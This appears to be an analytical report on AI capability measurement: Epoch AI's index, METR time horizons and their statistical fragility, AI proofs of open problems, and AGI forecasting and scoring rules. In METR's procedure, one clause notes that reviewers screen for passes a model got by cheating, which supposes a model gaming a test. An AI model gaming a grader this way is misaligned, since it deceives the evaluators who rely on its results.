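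Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The earlier trend pointed to 168 by then, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1, so Fable's score was almost exactly at the upper bound. GPT-6 Astra, available by early September, had also scored above the trend, which was then at about 165. Two records in a row above the trend hint that progress has sped up, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is one data point. Epoch AI had also changed its statistical method in the meantime, though this moved scores by only about a point on average.

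Differences of a point or two on Epoch AI's scale aren't worth arguing about, because Epoch refits the whole scale when new results arrive, so an old model's score can change without anyone retesting it. GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 in the September data and later 155.

A deeper objection is that ability isn't one quantity. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. The choice of benchmarks also matters, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice without adding any new questions.

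*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ and argues that the modelling assumptions determine the size of each step, so the 2024 speed-up may be an artefact of measurement. Ho and colleagues' own results do not rule this out. They found that the frontier's pace rose by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just short of their threshold of a twofold change. On artificial data with no speed-up, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

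The index is decent evidence that models have kept getting better at what benchmarks test, weaker evidence about changes in the pace of improvement, and weaker still about how well they do ordinary jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the two models at the top of the index met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

### Gaps in the public record

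Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but audited the data instead. The forecast was meant to relate each model's training compute to its capability, using METR's time horizon, a measure based on task length. The audit covers 62 systems up to 12 August 2026, of which 27 are closed, meaning their developers keep the model files private.

| Type of system | Number | With a training-compute estimate | With a METR time horizon | With both |
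|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Only seven systems have both figures. Costa warns that a line drawn through seven points wouldn't show whether compute, better algorithms, better data or a change in testing had caused the improvement. The gaps aren't random either, since none of the closed models from 2026 in the sample has a compute estimate, and forecasters need estimates for those models most.

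Costa also counted the sources of the audit's 71 substantive quantitative events. Of these events, 62 are benchmark results, and most of the others are field experiments or estimates of physical inputs. METR supplied 52 of the 71, or 73.2%. The list has 16 sources, but by a standard measure of concentration it is only as diverse as a list with 1.85 equally large sources. Any bias in METR's tasks or methods would therefore affect most of the evidence.

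That share probably exaggerates the problem a little. METR reports each model's horizon at two success rates, 50% and 80%, so two figures for each of 26 systems would account for its 52 events. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 58%. The audit also classes 54 of the 71 events as "laboratory releases", which could suggest that AI companies evaluated their own systems. Most of those events must be METR's, because all other evaluators together supplied only 19. Costa chose the systems for this analysis and says they aren't a census. METR's share of all AI testing could be much lower, but a forecaster relating compute to time horizons still faces the gap that Costa describes.

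The compute estimates are scarce and may also be wrong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

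This affects attempts to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing. Ho and colleagues do it with a second equation:

C_m = k × log(F_m) + b

F_m is the compute that went into training model m, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If outsiders overestimate F_m, they will underestimate b. A constant overestimate wouldn't change the trend, but a growing one would make progress in algorithms look slower than it is. The trend was already very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold.

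The answer matters to investors and sceptics because progress from better algorithms could continue despite a cut in spending on data centres. Kaplan says algorithms have dominated recent gains, but he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a cut might slow the search for better algorithms.

### Joining an old test to a new one

When a benchmark changes, a forecaster has to join the old scores to the new ones. The simplest check is to test some models on both versions and fit a line:

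new score = α + β × old score

METR revised its time-horizon test from version 1.0 to 1.1. Costa compared the two versions on a logarithmic scale, using seven systems tested on both, and estimated a slope (β) of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If the slope were 1, the new version would multiply every horizon by the same factor, and the growth rate would stay the same. At the estimated slope, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Someone who used old scores for early models and new scores for later ones could mistake part of that difference for faster progress.

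The choice of scale can also decide the result. Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 using plain percentages, 1.98 using their logarithms and 0.98 using a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Depending on the scale, an analyst could conclude that MMLU-Pro spreads models apart much more than MMLU did, or that it merely shifts all their scores. MMLU-Pro also has different questions with more answer options, so Costa treats this comparison as a stress test.

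Samples this small could reliably reveal only a slope error of about 25% or more. Costa estimates that testers would need 23 to 31 models tested on both versions to detect a 10% error. They could get this data by running a planned set of weak and strong models on both versions whenever they revise a test. Costa doesn't think forecasting is hopeless, but wants every dated forecast to state the test version, set-up, budget and method of joining behind it.

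### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid the worst of the contamination, because an answer nobody had found can't have been in the training data. The data may have included related ideas and partial results, but human mathematicians had those too.

The Riemann proof was the most famous of a series of computer-checked answers that AI produced in the autumn of 2026. Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that three days after the Riemann proof came out, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that earlier in November, a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 quantum-computing conjecture by its third day of work.

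Not every impressive proof is a test of this kind. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's last theorem in 30 hours, according to Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026). Translating the proof into that form is a considerable feat, but mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s.

Lists of AI successes leave out the failures. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, partly corrects for this by starting from a ranking of open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples (single cases that show a conjecture to be false) made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results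 over the past decade, so the AI results can't be explained simply by skill at finding counterexamples.

These results rule out the idea that models can only repeat what they have read. But they don't show how often a model succeeds when it tries, and the rate could be very low. If one attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

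If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof, the chance of getting at least one in 500 attempts is more than 99%. Someone with a perfect checker will therefore almost always find a proof, while someone without one has 500 answers, of which about five are right. These searches can be very large. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

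Mathematics also has ready-made problems. Mathematicians had already decided that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving and had stated exactly what a proof must establish. People still have to check that the computer version of a problem means the same as the original. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) describes how physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version before the company released its 1,147-page written proof in Yang–Mills theory, a part of mathematical physics.

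The results therefore support Narayanan's argument that AI does best where someone can verify the work, but they are weak evidence about jobs that lack a precise goal and a checker that is hard to fool. SWE-bench Verified shows that such a checker is hard to build even in software. At least 82 of its tasks were faulty, although they were small repairs to well-known programs and people had reviewed them in advance.

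## Task time horizons and the curves fitted to them

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as an amount of human working time. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Unlike a test score, which can't rise above 100%, a time horizon has no maximum. It is also easier to interpret than a point on a combined index, which means little to anyone who hasn't studied the index, because most people have a fair idea of how much work fits into two hours.

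The chart of these horizons has been unusually influential. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) presume that it has convinced many people that investment in AI will bring returns, and note that it has also helped campaigners who want to slow AI development. Both groups rely on the chart's rising line, so it matters how METR draws it.

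### From a stopwatch to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two.
2. The model gets the same instructions, plus a scaffold, and makes several separate attempts at each task. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for passes that the model got by cheating.
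3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task in human time, h is the horizon, and σ is the S-shaped function that Epoch AI also uses for its capability index. The slope β sets how quickly success falls away on longer tasks. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The same equation is easier to use in the form of odds:

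p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works alone. The model usually finishes the tasks it succeeds at several times faster than a person would. The people METR timed had no background in the project, much like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knew the code would often have been quicker. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't cover everything an experienced employee does in two hours. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task, because a manager could split them among a thousand people.

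The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the 2026 version had no usable human time, often because too few people succeeded, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. METR found in March 2026 that 80% of individual human attempts fell within about a factor of three of a task's likely true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates within a factor of four. A task that METR lists at eight hours could easily take a person four.

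### Half the time and nearly every time

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of β = 1, using natural logarithms. Its odds of success are then 16 hours divided by the length of the task. On a four-hour task the odds are 4 to 1, an 80% chance, so the 80% horizon is 4 hours. A 95% chance requires odds of 19 to 1, so the 95% horizon is 16 hours divided by 19, or about 51 minutes. A 99% chance requires odds of 99 to 1, so the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes.

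Marcus's objection to the 50% measure rests on this arithmetic. An employer who can accept only one failure in a hundred could hand over jobs of up to ten minutes, while someone who hears "16 hours" may imagine delegating two days of work.

The gap depends heavily on the slope:

| Chance of success | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour | 4 hours | 8 hours |
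| 95% | 3 minutes | 51 minutes | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| 99% | 6 seconds | 10 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes |

The slope of METR's fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) falls between the slopes in the first two columns. The model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours, and its 80% horizon was only a little over one hour. These figures support Marcus's case even more strongly than the example does.

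But the shallow slope is partly an artifact of the fitting method. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's curve gives such failures almost no probability unless its slope is gentle. A gentler slope lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. Other reasonable curves had a similar effect, lowering the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raising the 80% horizon by up to 100%. So the headline 50% figure probably slightly overstates what the newest models can do, and the 80% figure probably understates it.

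Horizons are still much shorter at higher reliability when a differently shaped curve is used. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming problems and compares it with simple exponential decay, in which the chance of success halves each time the human time required grows by a fixed amount. The two methods ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of similar length. Under exponential decay, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

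METR says that measuring the 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and time. One broken task, such as one with a faulty marking program, could also spoil the result, because a 99% success rate allows only one failure in a hundred attempts. METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects the same trend at higher levels of reliability.

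That reply is reasonable about growth, but it doesn't answer the complaint about level. If β stays the same, the horizons at all success rates double together, and the 99% horizon in the example will reach 16 hours once it has grown 99-fold. That takes about 6.6 doublings, or nearly four years at one doubling every seven months and two years at one every 3.6 months. The objection then becomes a claim about delay, and the delay is not very long if the faster trend holds. But β may not stay the same. Nobody has measured the trend at 99%, and Narayanan's group found that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy, which is a reason to doubt that the 99% trend is as fast as the measured one.

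METR's data also bear on Narayanan's question of whether a model fails the same tasks every time or fails at random. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, which took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. If each attempt had passed or failed independently at random, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have ended in all passes or all failures, but 83% did. Failures are thus more consistent than chance would make them, which is better for an employer than random failure.

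People aren't perfectly reliable either. One of METR's alternative curves caps the model's success rate at 99.5%, based on research in which people failed trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. A fair version of Marcus's test would compare the model with a person doing the same job and count the person's failures too.

### From an hour to a working week

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, with 170 tasks. The best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had just reached about an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, describes a larger set of 228 tasks and gives new estimates for 14 models. These are five of them:

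| Model | Released | Horizon on 170 tasks | Horizon on 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

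The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones, so the line became steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, though the models had not changed. Costa warned that joining an old test to a new one could have this effect. METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and calls the larger set an improvement overall. That may well be right, but changing the tasks was enough to shorten the doubling time by about a fifth.

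The larger task set was meant to have enough long tasks to measure stronger models. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, although people had been timed on only five of them. Within weeks, the set was no longer sufficient for the strongest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January her median guess for the end of the year had been 24 hours, and by early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

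An interval that wide isn't surprising when a handful of tasks decides the result. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon using only tasks it had kept private, the figure dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few long machine-learning problems, including one that Opus 4.6 passed on every attempt after Opus 4.5 had failed it every time. Leaked answers could produce such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR noted that Opus 4.6 generally does particularly well on this type of problem. METR concluded that the episode mainly shows how noisy the measure becomes near its upper end.

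In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The chart could still show that the best models were good at long software tasks, but it gave little information about how good they were. The interval for Mythos Preview contains the central estimate for Opus 4.6, so the horizon alone couldn't establish which model was stronger.

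METR responded with a new round of tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the new set includes far longer tasks than the old one and more open-ended work. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

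A working week is about 40 hours. Going from 12 hours in February to 40 in September, when GPT-6 Astra was available, takes about 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about one every four months. That roughly matches the published rate, though the tasks changed in between.

### Work that calls for judgement

Nearly all of the original tasks had answers that a program could check, which may be why models improved at them so quickly. AI companies train their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This method needs a quick, dependable signal of success, which is available for code and mathematics but not for choosing a research direction. Similarly, the three measures on which Epoch AI found that progress had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it cautioned that progress may not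 have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

METR's earlier findings were similar. Its agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of having a program grade it. In the November update, METR tested judgement more directly. Newsroom America describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

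METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is in slight tension with the finding that no design was useful, though presumably a design can be nearly competent and still not be something a specialist would want to run. Two verbal grades a year apart are not enough to show a trend, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

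The judgement tasks matter for recursive self-improvement because designing a good test for an AI system is part of AI research. If models keep doubling their time horizon on checkable work but remain mediocre at deciding what is worth doing, they'll speed researchers up without replacing them. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the shortfall, and he welcomed the more creative tests. The shortfall does fit the gradual-adoption view. A reader inclined to expect rapid transformation could point out that the models moved up a grade in a year, and that a week of checkable software work also seemed far off not long ago.

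METR has never offered the software horizon as a measure of all intellectual work. It found exponential trends in other fields too, but from very different starting levels, and expects horizons across the whole economy to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields human time may not even be the right yardstick. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found little correlation between human time and AI success at understanding videos, and that another group found human time a poor predictor on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A video that takes a person an hour to watch isn't necessarily harder to understand than a short one. Where length and difficulty come apart like this, a longer horizon means very little. (METR's separate experiments on whether AI makes programmers more productive measure something else again.)

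### Extending the line

A quantity that doubles every D months grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/D)

The horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 per year with a seven-month doubling time, and about 10 with a 3.6-month doubling time. After two years, a 40-hour horizon would reach about 430 hours (11 working weeks) at the slower rate and about 4,000 hours (two years of full-time work) at the faster rate.

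The estimated doubling time depends a lot on the start date of the fitted line. On the first set of tasks, METR found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 109 days for models since 2024. On the larger set, the figure since 2024 was 89 days. The November update's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is much faster than the original seven months but no faster than the rate METR calculated in January for recent models. The update therefore supports the claim that progress sped up around 2024 and has kept that pace, but it gives no sign of a further acceleration in 2026.

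Small gains in accuracy per step can produce exponential growth in horizons. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the model has the same chance q of getting each one right, and a single mistake fails the task. Its chance of completing the task is q^n. With 99% accuracy per step, the model gets through 69 steps about half the time. With 99.5%, it gets through 138. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, although a test of single steps would show an improvement of only half a percentage point. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) cites research along these lines, which found that diminishing gains on each step can add up to exponential growth in task length. Real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, and the lopsided pattern of passes and failures shows that the chance isn't the same on every task, but the example explains how a benchmark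 score can barely change while horizons grow rapidly.

Ge and colleagues themselves doubt the exponential. Their paper appeared in February 2026, and it used METR's first set of tasks and the 15 models that had been the best of their time. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the date of a model's release, and γ, δ₁ and δ₂ are numbers chosen to fit the data. Such a curve rises faster and faster up to a turning point, then more and more slowly towards a ceiling. Ge and colleagues put the turning point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

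That date implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes. At the turning point the expression in brackets is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so the horizon there is γ/2, half the ceiling of γ. In the data they used, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July. Their curve typically misses the points by only about 5 minutes, so its value on 6 June must have been close to 100 minutes.

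Later models exceeded the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes (4.8 hours) on the same tasks, but its interval was too wide for this to be strong evidence on its own. The result for Opus 4.6 was conclusive, because even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. The switch to a larger set of tasks can't explain the gap. The new set raised o3's estimate by 29%, and a ceiling 29% higher would still be only 4.3 hours. The low end of the interval for Mythos Preview was 8.5 hours.

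The curve went wrong partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured its errors. They minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves, not in their logarithms. A curve that gave GPT-4 a horizon of zero, when the measured figure was 5.4 minutes, would add 29 to the sum of squares. A miss of just 10% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes, would add about 300. The fit therefore follows the newest models closely and mostly ignores the years before 2024, when horizons were a few minutes long. Over about a year of recent models, a straight line, the middle of an S-curve and a piece of an exponential look much alike. METR fits the logarithms, so a miss by a factor of two counts equally for an old model and a new one. That is the better choice for testing whether growth is exponential, because exponential growth means growing by the same ratio over equal periods.

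Ge and colleagues were open about most of this. They wrote that their comparison of errors wasn't a fair one, that they had tested the curves only on the data used to fit them, and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Their stated aim was to show how fragile the forecasts were. They also had a more interesting model, in which a system's horizon is the product of its basic ability and its skill at reasoning:

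h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each part follows its own S-shaped curve. By their estimate, basic ability passed its turning point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models arrived, and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. The product of the two can look exponential for years because one part takes off as the other slows, but it then levels off unless somebody finds a third part. This projection stayed close to METR's until about July 2026, by which time both were probably too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives about six hours for July, but Mythos Preview had already passed 16 hours in May. The November figures show no levelling-off yet.

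The idea behind the model is more plausible than its dates. Progress may well depend on a series of separate inventions, and nobody can guarantee the next one. But a model that allows for new inventions can fit almost any history of growth, so its forecasts depend on whether those inventions come, and the curve contains no information about that.

METR has a more general argument against fitting S-shaped curves at this stage. Far below its ceiling, an S-shaped curve is almost the same as an exponential. At a tenth of the ceiling the two differ by only about 10%, while the uncertainty in a single model's horizon is often a factor of two in each direction. Tiny changes in the data can therefore change the estimated ceiling greatly. This is a good reason to distrust any estimate of the ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling. Until growth begins to slow, we can't use horizons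 to distinguish an exponential from an S-shaped curve with a very high ceiling, and extending the exponential trend for several years assumes that growth won't slow in that time.

### How much survives reanalysis

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption, rather than the exponential trend. They replaced log t in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log t), and fitted it to the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. The curve was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so half-hour tasks were scarcely harder for the models than two-minute ones.

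Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out some families of tasks, fitted the curve to the others and predicted the results on those left out. On average, their versions beat a version of METR's straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the new estimates for some of these models fell outside METR's original confidence intervals.

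These are mostly models of GPT-4's era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the correction barely changes the figures people now argue about. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability at software tasks, even if "minutes" is a slightly misleading name for the units.

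The consequences are more serious for the longer tasks added in November. Nobody had reason to expect difficulty to stay flat between 2 and 30 minutes, and it might do so again between a day and a week. If long tasks are often just bigger, with more files to change and no harder decisions, a model that can do a day's work might soon do a week's, and its horizon would rise sharply with little change in ability. The curve could also turn steep, and then real progress would barely move the horizon. A straight-line formula can't reveal either case. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside every such chart, which seems worth the small effort because it would help readers judge how much progress a doubling represents.

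Errors in the human times are a separate problem. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post from 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for the small number of people who tried each task, the tasks whose times were guesses, and the attempts in which people failed. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because an average of successes leaves out people who would have needed longer. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

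The doubling time stays steady because if every human time is too high by a factor of two, every horizon is too high by the same factor. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line moves up or down without tilting. If METR's "40 hours" is really 20, then at 3.6 months per doubling, the trend reaches 40 hours 3.6 months later.

Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the line's slope, and there are two candidates. METR suspects that it overestimates the lengths of its longest tasks, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. This would inflate the newest models' horizons and make growth look too fast. Using one method, METR estimates that correcting for noise would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler raises the opposite possibility, that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest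 people. Those tasks would then look too short, and growth would look too slow. It isn't clear from the published data whether METR did this, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the records that would settle it.

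## Forecasts by experts, markets and scenario writers

A fitted curve shows where a trend is heading, but people must still judge how long the trend will last and how it would affect jobs. Forecasters try to make these judgements precise enough to check, usually by giving a probability that a milestone will be reached by a certain date. Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main methods for predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. They found that the field lacks forecasts whose dates have passed, which makes it hard to know which forecasters to trust.

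### Turning opinions into probabilities

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to survey AI researchers. Each researcher estimates either the probability that AI will reach a milestone by a given year or the year by which that probability will reach a given level, and the surveyors report the median. In a 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060, and the 13-year shift suggests that neither date was very firmly grounded. Researchers know the technology, but they have no track record on this question, and optimists may be more likely to go into AI. Sarma and colleagues also cite an analysis, based on limited data, in which forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked.

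Some panels also include people who have proved good at forecasting in general. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a project that regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters". Most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They stayed accurate for several years, but the questions they answered were about geopolitics.

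A prediction market gets its probability from a price. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and costs 30 cents, the market's probability is about 30%, because anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying. This works well for events a few months away. For a contract that pays out in 2050, a trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would pay only about 31 cents, even if she were certain of winning. Few people want to tie up money for that long, so a rich participant can move the price cheaply.

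The website Metaculus avoids that problem by collecting probabilities and scoring them. Its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But a Metaculus question needs a milestone that someone can check, and Sarma and colleagues think this requirement narrows what counts as AGI and makes the forecast date earlier.

Other forecasters build a model and estimate its inputs. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report "Biological Anchors" estimated when AI developers could afford enough compute to match a biological anchor, such as the capacity of the human brain. Her median estimate was around 2050. Analysts who put newer trends into similar models get a date around 2030.

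The team behind the AI 2027 scenario also uses a model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain a simple version that predicts the "Automated Coder". This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The calculation is

months to go = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is how many times faster AI makes the company's engineers today, U is the speed-up that an Automated Coder would provide, and D is the number of months in which u − 1 doubles. Kokotajlo's median guesses in August 2026 were u = 2, D = 5 and U = 20, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. Other inputs in the same post lead to very different dates:

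| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | spring 2030 |
| 2 times (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 times (Anthropic staff's own estimate) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

The full model has many more inputs. The computer draws each one at random from a range the forecaster considers plausible, runs the model, and repeats this many times. If the Automated Coder arrives before 2030 in 70% of the runs, the model's probability of arrival before 2030 is 70%. The forecaster then adjusts the result for whatever they think the model leaves out. Halstead, for example, thought 70% by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

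The model's output is still opinion, though it's easier to argue with because the assumptions are visible. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo is encouraged that three setups of the model gave nearly the same date. But he guessed the inputs for all three, and the team admits that its existing views may have biased the guesses.

### Scoring a forecast

A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score:

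score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

To see why the rule is proper, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. She expects to score

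q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the last term, but she can make the other one zero by stating p = q. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and o, she would do better to exaggerate. If she believed the probability was 70%, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard in October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). Someone who always gave the correct answer a probability of about 72% would get the same score. GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has long since replaced, had a worse score of 0.101 but already beat the median member of the public.

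It takes many questions to show that one forecaster is better than another. Suppose each event has a 60% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 60% while another always says 80%. In the long run, their Brier scores would average 0.24 and 0.28, where lower is better. But luck affects the scores so much that it would take about 100 independent questions for the difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

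Questions about AI progress are usually far from independent. If models improve faster than expected, they'll probably exceed expectations on mathematics, coding and reading tests together. In the extreme case, one underlying cause decides every question, so either all the events happen or none do. The enthusiast then beats the careful forecaster 60% of the time, however many questions there are. For less extreme cases, a standard formula converts n questions with an average correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

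n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If forecasting questions have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, ten of them provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent questions, and adding more can't raise that figure above 2. Someone who was right about five benchmarks in one good year for AI has therefore given very little evidence of skill.

### Benchmarks and revenue

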